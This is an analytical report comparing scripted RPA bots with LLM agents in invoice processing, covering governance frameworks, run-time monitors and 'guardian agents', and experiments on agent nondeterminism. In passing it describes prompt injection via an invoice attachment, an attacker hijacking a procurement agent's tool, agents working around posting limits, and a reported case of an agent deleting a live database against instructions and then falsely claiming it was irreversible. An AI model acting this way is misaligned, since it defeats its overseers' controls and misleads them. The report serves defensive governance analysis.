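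Camunda lets the model decide more. In *Key Principles in Designing Agents for Production*, Deehan (2026) treats invoice approval as a fixed process and invoice disputes as work for an agent, because disputes vary too much to script. For a dispute, developers define the tasks that might be needed, and the model chooses which to run as the case develops. Camunda's process engine carries out each task and returns the result to the model. A reviewer can read the list of tasks and the fixed process around them, but not the order in which the model will use them. Johnson would also put gatekeeper steps in front of tools that move money, so that an agent can never call those tools directly. Camunda bases its advice on work with more than 130 customers, which led to over 30 working prototypes aimed at production.

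In this design, all four assumptions hold for the bot and none holds for the agent. Once the bot starts, the script determines what happens, the limits apply and one test per route is enough. Before that, the agent chooses what to read, whom to email and whether to start the bot. An instruction hidden in an attachment can't make the bot skip a check, but it might lead the agent to email one supplier's prices to another. The company therefore has to test the agent on whole cases, several times each. This is more work than testing the model's choice from a list of orders.

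In the same article, UiPath also uses "controlled agency" to cover more than this division of labour, including computer-use agents that see a screen and act across several applications themselves, with no bot in between. A company that buys a product under that name still has to check which of its processes end in a scripted bot.

### A script that a model writes once

A company can also use the model only before the automation goes live. The model writes a script, a person reviews it, and the script then runs like any other bot. This option is the closest to Trefler's proposal. Pega (2025) offers it through Blueprint, whose AI agents work with human experts to draft workflows, data structures and screens.

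Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, describes a version from the company Selfotix for use on websites. A program strips a web page down to its meaningful elements, and the model writes the complete workflow in a single call. A person accepts, rejects or corrects the workflow before a simple engine runs it. For a five-step job repeated 500 times, Chundru estimates model costs of $150 if an agent decides every step, about $15 if it reuses most of its earlier work, and at most $0.10 if the model writes the script once.

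In tests, attempts to produce a usable script succeeded 46 times out of 50 for extracting data, 47 out of 50 for identifying a website's technology, and 8 out of 10 for filling in forms. Form filling is the task most like posting an invoice, and the usable scripts for it reached the correct result in 95% of runs. Chundru reports that small manual corrections can bring reliability close to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues record a person performing a task once. For each click, their system stores the target and the elements around it, then looks for the same arrangement on the live screen. It acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold; otherwise it retries a few times before reporting a failure. In the pilot, it completed all 16 tasks, taking 34 seconds on average compared with 329 for the Gemini agent. Small models on the user's computer help it recognise the screen, but no language model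 chooses the next action. The researchers plan to record an agent's run instead of a person's, but have not yet done so.

El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, do work from agents' runs. Suppose the invoice agent had handled several hundred invoices without order numbers. Their method would turn those runs into a workflow in five stages:

1. Group the runs that served the same purpose.
2. Remove retries, dead ends and searches whose results the agent never used.
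3. Fix the order of two actions only if the later one uses a value that could have come only from the earlier one. The search for goods received needs the order number, so it must follow the search for orders.
4. Classify every value as constant, supplied by the user, copied from an earlier result, calculated, or in need of a model's judgement.
5. Write the workflow, but refuse if the runs leave an irreversible action unclear.

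The third stage does well on travel-planning dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies. About 93% of the dependencies it proposed were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. It scores about 0.94 on a measure that combines the two, compared with 0.71 for a rule that links consecutive actions.

The evidence for whole workflows is much thinner, because El Yadouni and Li tried only two procedures. One, a request for money through the payment app Venmo, shrank from 34 calls to 11. On runs withheld from the compiler, the workflow passed 15 of the benchmark's 21 checks. The failed cases needed a branch that none of the other runs contained, and the workflow escalated them instead of acting. The compiler rejected the other procedure because the runs didn't settle an irreversible action. Since a language model does the compiling, a second attempt on the same runs might give a different workflow.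 *AutoRPA* has the same aim and distills an agent's decisions into reusable RPA functions.

A finished script with no model step is a software bot, so all four assumptions still hold for it. The difficulty moves to the review, because the reviewer of a generated script has to work out why each step is there, without a developer who wrote it and can explain. For example, if every recorded invoice came from one warehouse, the compiler might treat that warehouse as a constant. The script would then search the wrong stock records for invoices from any other warehouse, and the reviewer would have to notice that the value looked too specific.

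The system also needs a way to choose which cases go to the script. El Yadouni and Li use a router that sends each request to the most similar workflow, or to a general agent if no workflow is similar enough. They haven't tested the router's accuracy, and they note that this matters when the last step moves money. Pega makes a further exception by letting users call on Blueprint during live work to automate a process that nobody has defined yet. This leaves little time for the review that Trefler's argument depends on.

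### When a correct workflow carries a wrong judgement

Suppose both of the supplier's open orders are for €8,400 and the model picks the wrong one. The bank account matches, there is no earlier posting, the amounts agree and the total is below the approval limit, so the bot posts the invoice and logs no errors. If 500 invoices a month lacked an order number and the model chose correctly 98% of the time, ten a month would be matched to the wrong order. Ali and colleagues warn that such errors spread into other records and later decisions. When the invoice for the wrongly chosen order arrives, that order may already be closed, and a clerk will have to sort out both invoices.

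Accuracy and predictability are different properties, but Pega contrasts being "98% accurate" with being "100% predictable" as if a company had to choose between them. The bot with the outdated tax code was entirely predictable and wrong every time. A fixed workflow around a model makes the other steps predictable but doesn't change the accuracy of the model's judgement. If the bank in Trefler's example put its model inside a workflow but let the model decide who gets a loan, two similar customers could still receive different answers.

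Johnson would answer that rules or people, not the agent, should make the final decision. In Camunda's example of customer identity checks, the agent collects and summarises the evidence, a fixed decision table determines whether the customer passes, and a person handles the borderline cases. This works well where a rule can check an answer even if it couldn't have found it. In the invoice process, the script could send every case with two equal orders to a clerk. There may be no such rule for a dispute about damaged goods. The defence is then that the harm is limited, because a wrong order number can't change a bank account or skip an approval.

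### What a company gives up

Companies bought agents to handle the cases that scripts couldn't, and a tightly confined model handles few of them. Deehan concedes that the unpredictable part of a process often has the highest potential return. A company that uses a model only to match order numbers still pays clerks to chase missing deliveries and settle disputes. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or set the path in advance.

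The usual reply is to fix every step around the dispute and let an agent handle the dispute itself. That is sensible, but the agent still chooses its own path there, so the objection still holds for the cases that matter most to it. El Yadouni and Li's router has the same problem, because its general agent would receive the unusual requests, for which the company has the fewest past runs to learn from. Sending those requests to a clerk would solve this, but the company would lose the saving from automating them.

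*UI-Mate* (2026) instead treats a recorded run as a guide. Before each call to the model, the system supplies a summary of the completed, current and upcoming parts of the task. The summary leaves out the recorded clicks and screen positions, so the agent has to work from the live screen and can adapt when the layout changes. A reviewer who read the recording still couldn't predict exactly what the agent would do.

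### When the screen changes

An update to the accounting system can break a generated script, just as it can break any other bot. Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem by locating a button by its position relative to its neighbours, so the script still works when a window is resized or the layout changes slightly. But their system can't reason about what it finds. In a calendar, it can only select the date used in the recording, because any other date may need a different number of clicks. An invoice bot built this way couldn't select a new posting date from a calendar each day.

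Chundru proposes that when a screen element is missing, the engine should stop and call the model again to find a replacement, keeping the order of the steps the same. Model costs then depend on how often the screens change, not on how many invoices the company processes. How often screens change in practice has not yet been measured.

A repair of this kind also changes a released script. Suppose an update replaces the "Save" button with "Save as draft" and "Save and pay". A model that selected "Save and pay" would turn step 11 into a payment without altering the order of the steps. If repairs take effect at once, such a change reaches the live system unreviewed. Reviewing each repair first prevents this, but the bot must then wait for a person, as broken bots always have, although the person now starts with a proposed fix.

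Silent failures remain a problem. Chundru's engine also calls the model when the extracted data break the expected format, for example when an amount is missing, but it wouldn't react to a wrong amount in the right format.

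## The view that agents need a different kind of governance

Companies most want agents for cases that a fixed process leaves out, such as disputes and missing orders. Some analysts and consultants argue from these cases that controls set before release can't govern a system that makes its decisions while running, so companies need controls that check and limit the agent as it works. The research firms Forrester and Gartner and the consultancy Bain hold versions of this view.

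### Why controls set before release fall short

Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework*, a guide for technology and security managers, argues that having a person approve every action stops working once agents make "thousands of autonomous micro decisions". Suppose the invoice agent makes 12 tool calls per invoice, as many as the bot has steps. At 10,000 invoices a month, that is 120,000 calls. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 1,000 hours, the monthly working time of six or seven people. Forrester's *Introducing AEGIS* also warns that the volume would wear reviewers out.

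The company doesn't have to approve every call. Four of the agent's eight tools only read information, and a fifth asks a manager for approval. The company could focus its approvals on the other three, which correct a supplier's record, post an invoice or send an email. The bot asked a manager only about invoices above €10,000, and if 5% of invoices exceed that amount, the manager sees 500 a month. The volume of calls therefore rules out approving all of them, but the company could still approve a well-chosen few, although it is difficult to choose them in advance.

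Permitted actions can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose an invoice arrives with a bank account that differs from the one on record. The agent is allowed to post invoices and, because suppliers sometimes change banks, to correct their records. If it concludes that the record is out of date, it can copy the new account into the record and then post the invoice, which now matches. A permission check on each action would allow both, and if the invoice is forged, the company pays the forger. Bain has this kind of case in mind when it warns that an agent can do catastrophic damage without exceeding its permissions.

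A reviewer who foresaw this sequence could forbid it, but nobody can list every sequence that eight tools allow. Some harm also depends on the content of an action. For example, an agent that is allowed to email suppliers shouldn't send one supplier's prices to another. Forrester concludes that companies must check an agent's intent as well as its permissions. Nobody can observe intent directly, so in practice a company can compare the agent's actions with a written description of its purpose. The quality of the check therefore depends on the quality of that description.

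Investigating a mistake afterwards is also harder with the agent. The reason for the bot's action can usually be worked out from its log. If the bot stopped at step 8, the amounts differed by more than 2%, because the script contains no other reason to stop there. The agent's log might show that it matched the €8,400 invoice to one of two open orders, but not why it chose that one. Forrester therefore wants companies to record prompts and reasoning steps along with actions and errors.

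Recorded reasoning gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it is still the agent's own account. Bain wants companies to check the systems the agent touched to verify what happened. It cites a 2025 case on the coding platform Replit, in which an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions. The agent then falsely told the developer that the deletion was irreversible.

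Bain also points out that a release approval goes out of date. An agent depends on models, tools and connections that other companies update on their own schedules, sometimes without notice.

### What Forrester's AEGIS framework adds

Forrester introduced AEGIS (Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails for Information Security), a framework with six domains, in August 2025. The last domain, Zero Trust, is named after a security approach in which systems verify each request, even those from inside the company's network. The table compares the domains with the controls on the invoice bot.

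| Domain | What Forrester asks for | Closest control on the bot | No counterpart on the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | Continuous monitoring and policies written as code | Register, design document and automatic script check | Detection of gradual changes in behaviour |
| Identity and access | An owner, an identity and vaulted credentials for each agent | Owner, account and vaulted password | Permissions granted for one task and then withdrawn |
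| Data security and privacy | A common definition of sensitive data, with masking and encryption | The fixed fields that the script reads | Limits based on the purpose of each request for data |
| Application security | Threat modelling and checks on code that agents write | Code review and release test | Secure design of prompts and an inventory of AI components |
| Threat management | Detailed logs and prepared responses to incidents | Log entries and error reports | Records of reasoning, and detection of prompt injection and invented facts |
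| Zero Trust | Isolation of agents and checks at their connections to other systems | List of approved applications | Limits on the decisions an agent may make |

Most entries in the last column exist because an agent chooses its own steps. A bot's behaviour can't drift while its script and applications stay the same, and its script already determines why it reads each field.

Forrester calls the limits on an agent's decisions "least agency." The process vendors have a similar rule, to use as little autonomy as possible, but they follow it by writing decisions into a workflow. Forrester would let the agent plan its own path and restrict what it may decide along the way. For example, a company could let the agent match an invoice to an order when only one order fits, but require a clerk to choose when two do.

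Forrester's timetable makes it hard to adopt AEGIS quickly. Companies establish governance in the first three months, work on identities and data for the next three, and secure how they build and run agents over the following six. Least agency comes after the first year. A company that released its invoice agent in the first month would run it for a year without the control that most clearly distinguishes AEGIS from older security practice. TechTarget's *How the AEGIS framework mitigates agentic AI risks* adds that older systems may need expensive modernisation before they can support the controls.

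Forrester also wants security managers to think in terms of "probability of success" instead of "block or allow". That may help a company decide how closely to watch an agent, but the posting tool must still accept or refuse each invoice. Somebody has to set a probability threshold for that decision, and a threshold is the same kind of rule used to govern deterministic bots. Forrester illustrates its guide with hypothetical scenarios and gives no error rates from companies that have adopted AEGIS.

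### Rules in the platform

Bain says most controls on generative AI so far consist of documents and meetings, such as intake assessments, governance forums and requests to review boards. These can't keep up with hundreds of agents that each act thousands of times a day. Bain would write the controls as code in the platform that runs the agents. The platform would then apply each rule to every agent every time, without relying on someone to remember to check a written policy.

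In the invoice process, the platform could refuse any posting above €10,000 that lacks a manager's approval. For irreversible actions, Bain wants the agent to state its plan and a person to confirm it before the agent acts. The platform could also cap spending, running time and the number of tool calls in a row. A cap of 20 calls per invoice would stop an agent that kept searching for a missing order, but changing a bank account and posting the invoice takes only two calls, so preventing that requires a rule about those particular actions.

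Bain's criticism of committees is convincing, but it applies less to bots than to chatbots and other assistants. Step 9 of the invoice script was already a rule in code that ran every time. Companies lose that kind of control when they replace a bot with an agent, and Bain wants to restore it. Bain also expects most companies to adopt a control platform from a large vendor and add their own controls, so its advice is close to what UiPath sells.

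### Agents that supervise other agents

Gartner (2025) proposes that AI do much of the supervising. Its "guardian agents" combine AI with fixed rules and come in three types. Reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track its actions so that a person or another system can follow up, and protectors change or block actions as they happen. In the invoice process, a reviewer might check the agent's emails, a monitor might report a changed bank account, and a protector might stop the posting that would follow.

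Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst, argues that people can't keep up with errors and attacks in systems of many agents that communicate at high speed. But when Gartner polled 147 IT leaders at a webinar in May 2025, only 4% had deployed more than a dozen agents and another 24% had deployed a few. Large systems of agents were still rare at that time, although a single busy agent can already take more actions than a person can check. A later Gartner survey, which TechTarget cites, found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years.

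A guardian could greatly reduce the work left for people. Suppose 50 of the month's 10,000 invoices would go wrong, and the guardian stops 90% of those and 2% of the correct ones. A clerk would then receive 244 cases, 45 of them real errors, and five errors would get through. But if the guardian uses the same model as the agent, both may misread the same invoices, and the guardian would then catch far fewer than 90% of the errors. A company therefore has to measure the guardian's catch rate on the mistakes its own agent makes.

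Gartner expects guardian agents to make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. It published its first market guide to them in February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The guide shows that a market exists but doesn't show that the products work, because Gartner's market guides describe what vendors offer without rating them.

### The guidance from six cybersecurity agencies

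On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Supporters of a new kind of governance and supporters of the existing kind could both cite it in support of their views.

Forrester writes in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* that the Five Eyes guidance and AEGIS both respond to the fact that "existing security frameworks are not sufficient" for agents. It offers AEGIS, which has 39 controls, as the way to put the guidance into practice.

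The agencies' wording supports only part of this. The agencies tell organisations to manage agent security within established cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a "separate or standalone discipline". They reason that AI systems are still IT systems, with software, hardware and networks that face familiar threats. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, listed alignment with existing frameworks first among the guidance's recommendations.

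But the agencies also want to add run-time controls that those existing security frameworks may lack. They warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, that agents may act differently on identical prompts, and that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that what matters is hard to find. They recommend checking authorisation for each request at a central point while the agent runs, and having a second agent compare new tasks with policy before the first agent carries them out.

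In their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners name identity management, layered defences, monitoring and incident response among the established practices. An RPA vendor can cite the guidance in support of its accounts and logs, but the guidance doesn't endorse bot governance or provide evidence that script review or a single release test will work on an agent.

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the invoice process. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Narrower permissions, a control that long predates agents, would have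 prevented much of the damage. A fresh check at each request, which the agencies also recommend, might have caught more of it.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is that organisations limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They describe suitable work as repetitive and well defined, which is close to the work Kompella recommends for bots. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. A company that applied the low-risk limit literally could let an agent sort incoming invoices, but probably not post them or change bank details. Elsewhere the agencies recommend human approval for "high stakes actions", so they seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work.

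The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Crowell suggests in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) that it could influence what the US government requires of its AI suppliers.

### What US bank supervisors did

Banks have long had separate guidance for managing the risks of statistical and financial models. Three US agencies revised the guidance in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets out its scope. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They also excluded deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance would therefore not cover the invoice bot or the invoice agent if a bank owned them.

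Agents are still subject to oversight despite the exclusion. According to Management Solutions, a consultancy, supervisors expect banks to choose controls for excluded systems through their wider risk management. The exclusion also doesn't show that the supervisors wanted a new governance discipline, because at that stage they only planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk, but it accepts that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or updates change its behaviour. That concern is a large part of the case for run-time controls, but the OCC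 addresses it within existing supervision, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

The OCC also considers what a system can do more important than how sophisticated it is. In its example, reported in National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a simple, rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. By the same reasoning, a bot that can release payments may deserve more attention than a language model that summarises disputes.

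### What practitioners expect

Vu and colleagues interviewed 22 people who manage business processes about what they would want. The participants came from several industries and mostly worked at large multinational companies. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, some taken from their research questions and others from the conversations.

The participants wanted to set an agent's autonomy according to risk. It could prepare data by itself, but people would keep control over changes to systems and messages to outsiders. Under this approach, the invoice agent could use its search tools freely, but a person would control supplier corrections and external emails. Some participants would start with simple tasks and give the agent more freedom as trust grew. The participants also wanted documentation to vary. One needed only a record of the decision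 itself for routine decisions, but wanted to see how the agent had reached complex ones.

None of the 22 interviewees had practical experience with such agents, and only ten knew the term "agentic AI". Their answers therefore show what experienced process managers expect, often by analogy with RPA, but not which controls work. The researchers acknowledge this and call for studies of how the governance of agents should differ from that of RPA.

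### Is an agent like an employee?

One participant reasoned that an agent would replace a full-time employee, so the company should give it the same framework, including guidance on how to handle difficulties. Bain likewise recommends treating each agent "like an employee", with its own identity and credentials, and a job description that sets its goals and limits.

The comparison between agents and clerks works well for permissions and supervision, so it also supports the case for extending bot governance. It supports a gradual start too, because a company can give an agent easy cases first, as it would a new clerk.

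Existing governance works less well where a control relies on how people behave. Forrester argues that employees who meet an obstacle try a few ways around it and then ask for help or give up, while agents keep trying. A clerk whose posting limit blocks a €12,000 invoice will probably ask the manager, partly because they could be fired for splitting it into smaller ones. An agent has no job to lose and may treat the limit as one more obstacle. Some clerks do split invoices, and Forrester exaggerates when it calls agents' willpower infinite, since a cap on tool calls ends any run. But the company can't count on deterrence to make such attempts rare among agents.

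Separation of duties also depends on people differing from one another. A second signature adds protection because two clerks have different experience and would have to conspire to commit fraud. Two agents built on the same model may accept the same forged invoice without any conspiracy. Trust earned over time is also harder to carry over to agents. A clerk who has worked well for a year is still the same person the next morning, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, and the company then needs new tests to regain confidence in the agent.

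An agent's mistakes can also accumulate faster than a person's. If a clerk who handles 50 invoices a day misunderstands a tax rule, a supervisor who notices after five days has at most 250 invoices to correct. An agent that handles the company's full volume could do as much damage in a week as the bot with the outdated tax code. The agent also can't be held accountable for that damage. Bain would hold the person who authorised the agent responsible, while the practitioners would divide responsibility among the organisation, its business leaders and the developers, with the organisation ultimately liable.

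Comparing agents to employees helps in deciding what permissions and supervision they need, but it gives little reason to trust an agent to show restraint or a second agent to be independent of the first. Forrester gives agents their own identity class because they behave differently from both human users and ordinary machine accounts.

### How much of the old control set remains

In practice, supporters of a new kind of governance keep most of the old controls. Bain recommends a central register that records each agent's owner, permissions and stage of development. It also recommends a tested off switch, a way to undo an agent's actions, and a gradual release, starting with synthetic data, followed by a trial alongside people and a small pilot. Forrester begins with an inventory and rules on acceptable use, then covers accounts and passwords.

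The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners adapt separation of duties to agents. They recommend dividing agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", forbidding them to change their own permissions, and isolating high-risk agents from others. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs, much as the federal guidance on bots keeps the administrator who runs a bot away from its code.

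In this view, script reviews and release tests are much less useful for agents than for bots. Its supporters don't expect a reviewer to predict an agent's actions by reading a script, and they don't treat a release test as lasting proof. Bain still wants tests before launch but would continue them for as long as the agent runs. Human approval remains, but the company has to require it for kinds of action instead of at a numbered step. The six agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

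The company with the invoice agent would therefore keep the bot's register entry, account, password vault, log, approval limit and off switch. It would add checks on each tool call, records of the agent's reasoning and continuous tests. UiPath now sells many of these controls as an extension of bot governance, so the two camps disagree more about when a company needs them than about which ones it needs. Bain wants the run-time controls in place before the agent goes live because it doesn't think companies can safely add them later.

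## Whether reading an agent's instructions shows what it will do

A reviewer who reads step 9 of the invoice script knows what will happen to a €12,000 invoice, because the computer carries out the step as written. The agent instead has a prompt, which might include the sentence "Ask a manager before you post any invoice above €10,000." The reviewer can read that just as easily, but whether the agent follows it depends on how the model responds to it together with everything else in its input, including the invoice, the supplier's record and the agent's own earlier steps.

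### Why a prompt only influences the agent

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* how a language model's output becomes an action. The model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A program called a decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The surrounding software then reads the output as an action, such as a call to the posting tool. The prompt affects the scores because it is part of the text, so the sentence about the manager makes a request for approval more likely. But nothing in the mechanism requires the request to come before the posting.

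Rewording an agent's instructions in ways that look harmless to a reader can therefore change what it does, whereas deleting a comment from a script has no effect on the bot. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites earlier research in which superficial changes to a prompt's format caused large swings in results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes rewording among its tests because an agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike.

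A prompt also does not cover most unusual cases, such as the €8,400 invoice without an order number, so the reviewer has to guess what the agent will do with them. Guessing is harder because the same prompt and invoice can lead to different actions on different runs.

### Sampling

Most decoders don't always pick the token with the highest score. They turn the scores into probabilities and draw from them:

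*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, the randomness setting that UiPath's customers can cap. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer-support agent choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity, they treat each action as a single token.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
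|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent would look up the order in about 64 of 100 identical cases, escalate 20 and deny 2 outright. Its next step would start from a different situation depending on which action it had taken.

Yagubyan measured this kind of variation using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call, so only the model could cause a difference. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1. The order in which they called the tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical and two runs of 12 calls that differ in one call score 0.92. The arguments, meaning the values an agent passes to a tool, were less similar, averaging 0.69 overall and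 0.52 for deliberately vague requests.

Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments harmless because it didn't predict whether the agent succeeded. Many of the differences were only in the wording of a search or a message. This is less reassuring for the invoice agent, whose arguments include the supplier, the amount and the order number. The tasks were also short, with the hard ones averaging three calls, so the invoice agent would have more opportunities to take a different path.

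In a different setting, Mehta (2026, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. The ten runs for each question contained 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences on average, depending on the model.

### Numerical effects at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the decoder picks the token with the highest score. Some reasoning models reject this setting, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark. Where it is available, it greatly reduces variation but doesn't eliminate it.

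The rest comes partly from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can change a word in a model's answer. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, with the same question and the same text up to that point, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

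The order of the calculations can change because a server processes requests from several customers in one batch. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, are the main reason hosted models give different outputs for the same input. The invoice agent could therefore handle the same difficult invoice differently depending on how many other customers are using the model at that moment.

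Yuan and colleagues ran small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a set of competition maths problems and about 1 point on a second set of maths problems. The variation nearly disappeared with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding matters most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent is therefore most likely to vary on close decisions, such as which of two open orders an invoice belongs to.

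In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 coding-agent runs, half of them at temperature zero, on 500 software problems. Even at temperature zero, the share of problems one agent solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten identical rounds. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. The runs split before either had used a tool, so nothing the agent observed could have caused the difference.

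Companies that run their own models can remove most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the model-serving software SGLang that makes outputs repeatable, even with sampling, but runs about 34% slower on average. A company that rents a model usually can't do the same, because the provider controls the batches.

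### Small differences in what the agent observes

Repeatable calculations help only if the agent receives the same text each time. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) argues that small differences in what tools return can make runs diverge even when the decoder is deterministic. A search might list two open orders in a different sequence, or a page might load more slowly. Such details don't affect the invoice bot unless one of its steps tests for them, but anything that enters the agent's text can affect its next choice.

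Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested whether agents given the same instructions repeat their results on a standard set of desktop tasks. In one test, they ran three smaller models at temperature zero, with a serving method that removes batch effects. One model, Qwen, solved 29.3% of tasks in an average run but only 16.6% in all three runs. The other two models had gaps of about 8 points. Because this setup removed the models' own randomness, the most likely cause is small differences in timing or on the screen.

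The researchers then made cosmetic changes to the screen that had nothing to do with the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved on all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi's barely changed. A bot that finds buttons by name would probably ignore such changes, but one that relies on screen positions might not.

To replay a run exactly, an investigator therefore needs the same model, serving conditions and random numbers, and a copy of every search result and record the agent saw. Hydari and Iqbal suggest recording tool outputs for this purpose. Such a replay can help explain last month's wrong posting, but someone reviewing the prompt needs to know how the agent will treat future invoices.

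### UiPath and a computer-use agent on three tasks

The experiments so far compare agents with themselves. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) automated three practice exercises from the RPA community, once as a UiPath script and once as a prompt for Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In the invoice exercise, the software had to read four invoices in two layouts and write six values from each to a file.

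| Task | Bot's successful runs | Agent's successful runs | Bot's average time | Agent's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a web form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 139.8 s | not available |
| Report when a share price falls below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 53.9 s | 109.8 s |
| Extract data from four invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20.0 s | 202.8 s |

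The agent tried the web form only once because its application froze after several actions, and restarting the application erased the agent's progress. Before the freeze, the agent had found the right fields despite the changing layout, so this failure has more to do with the software around the model than with the model's choices.

In the invoice task, the agent sometimes opened LibreOffice, an office suite it didn't need, and the run then usually failed. A reviewer reading the prompt would have had no reason to expect this, because the prompt named a different program, a simple text editor.

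The experiment is too small to give a reliable failure rate. The bot and the agent each ran each task ten times, and neither task shows a statistically significant difference between them. Across both tasks, the agent succeeded in 15 of 20 runs and the bot in 20 of 20, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 20. Writing the agent's invoice prompt took about 15 minutes, compared with four hours for the bot's script, although the four hours included time the developer spent learning to use text recognition and fixing an error. Each of the agent's invoice runs cost about $0.28, or $0.07 per invoice.

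### The same medical reports, a week apart

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a bot and an agent on real work. Both had to download mammography and breast ultrasound reports, and no other documents, from a laboratory's web portal for a doctor in Brazil. The bot was a script written with Playwright, a library for controlling browsers. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite at a low temperature. Each processed the same 69 patients twice, seven days apart, with 71 reports to collect each time.

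| Measure | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of required reports collected), first round | 100% | 92.96% |
| Recall, second round | 100% | 100% |
| Reports missed, both rounds | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong downloads, both rounds | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy, both rounds | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

All five missed reports came from the first round. The published differences between the rounds imply that the agent made 12 errors in the first round and 4 in the second, out of 228 decisions in each. The bot made two errors in one round and three in the other.

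Whether the researchers could explain the errors matters more for script review than the difference in accuracy. They traced the bot's wrong downloads to a rule that sometimes read the wrong part of the page or read it before it had loaded. They corrected the rule, and the fault did not recur. For the agent, they could suggest only that the model's probabilistic decisions may have led to the wrong downloads, and they left the change in recall for future research. Nobody had noticed the bot's faulty rule before the run, so reading a script doesn't catch every mistake, but the researchers could still find the cause in the script afterward.

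The design doesn't show why the agent changed. The portal's layout stayed the same, but the agent could switch to a fallback model when the main one was unavailable, so different models may have handled parts of the two rounds.

Schulz and colleagues also report a complete-download rate of 100% for both systems, which conflicts with their error counts. A rate of 100% means that every registered patient's expected reports were collected, but the agent missed five required reports in the first round. At least one of the 65 registered patients therefore had an incomplete set, so the rate for that round can't have been above 98.5%. The figures would be consistent if a patient counted as complete whenever either round found everything, but that isn't in the paper's definition. The paper's conclusion that the bot and the agent were equally reliable depends on this rate, which the error counts don't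 support.

### What newer models change

Both experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite was small and inexpensive even for its generation. A company choosing an agent now should expect fewer failures than the experiments found.

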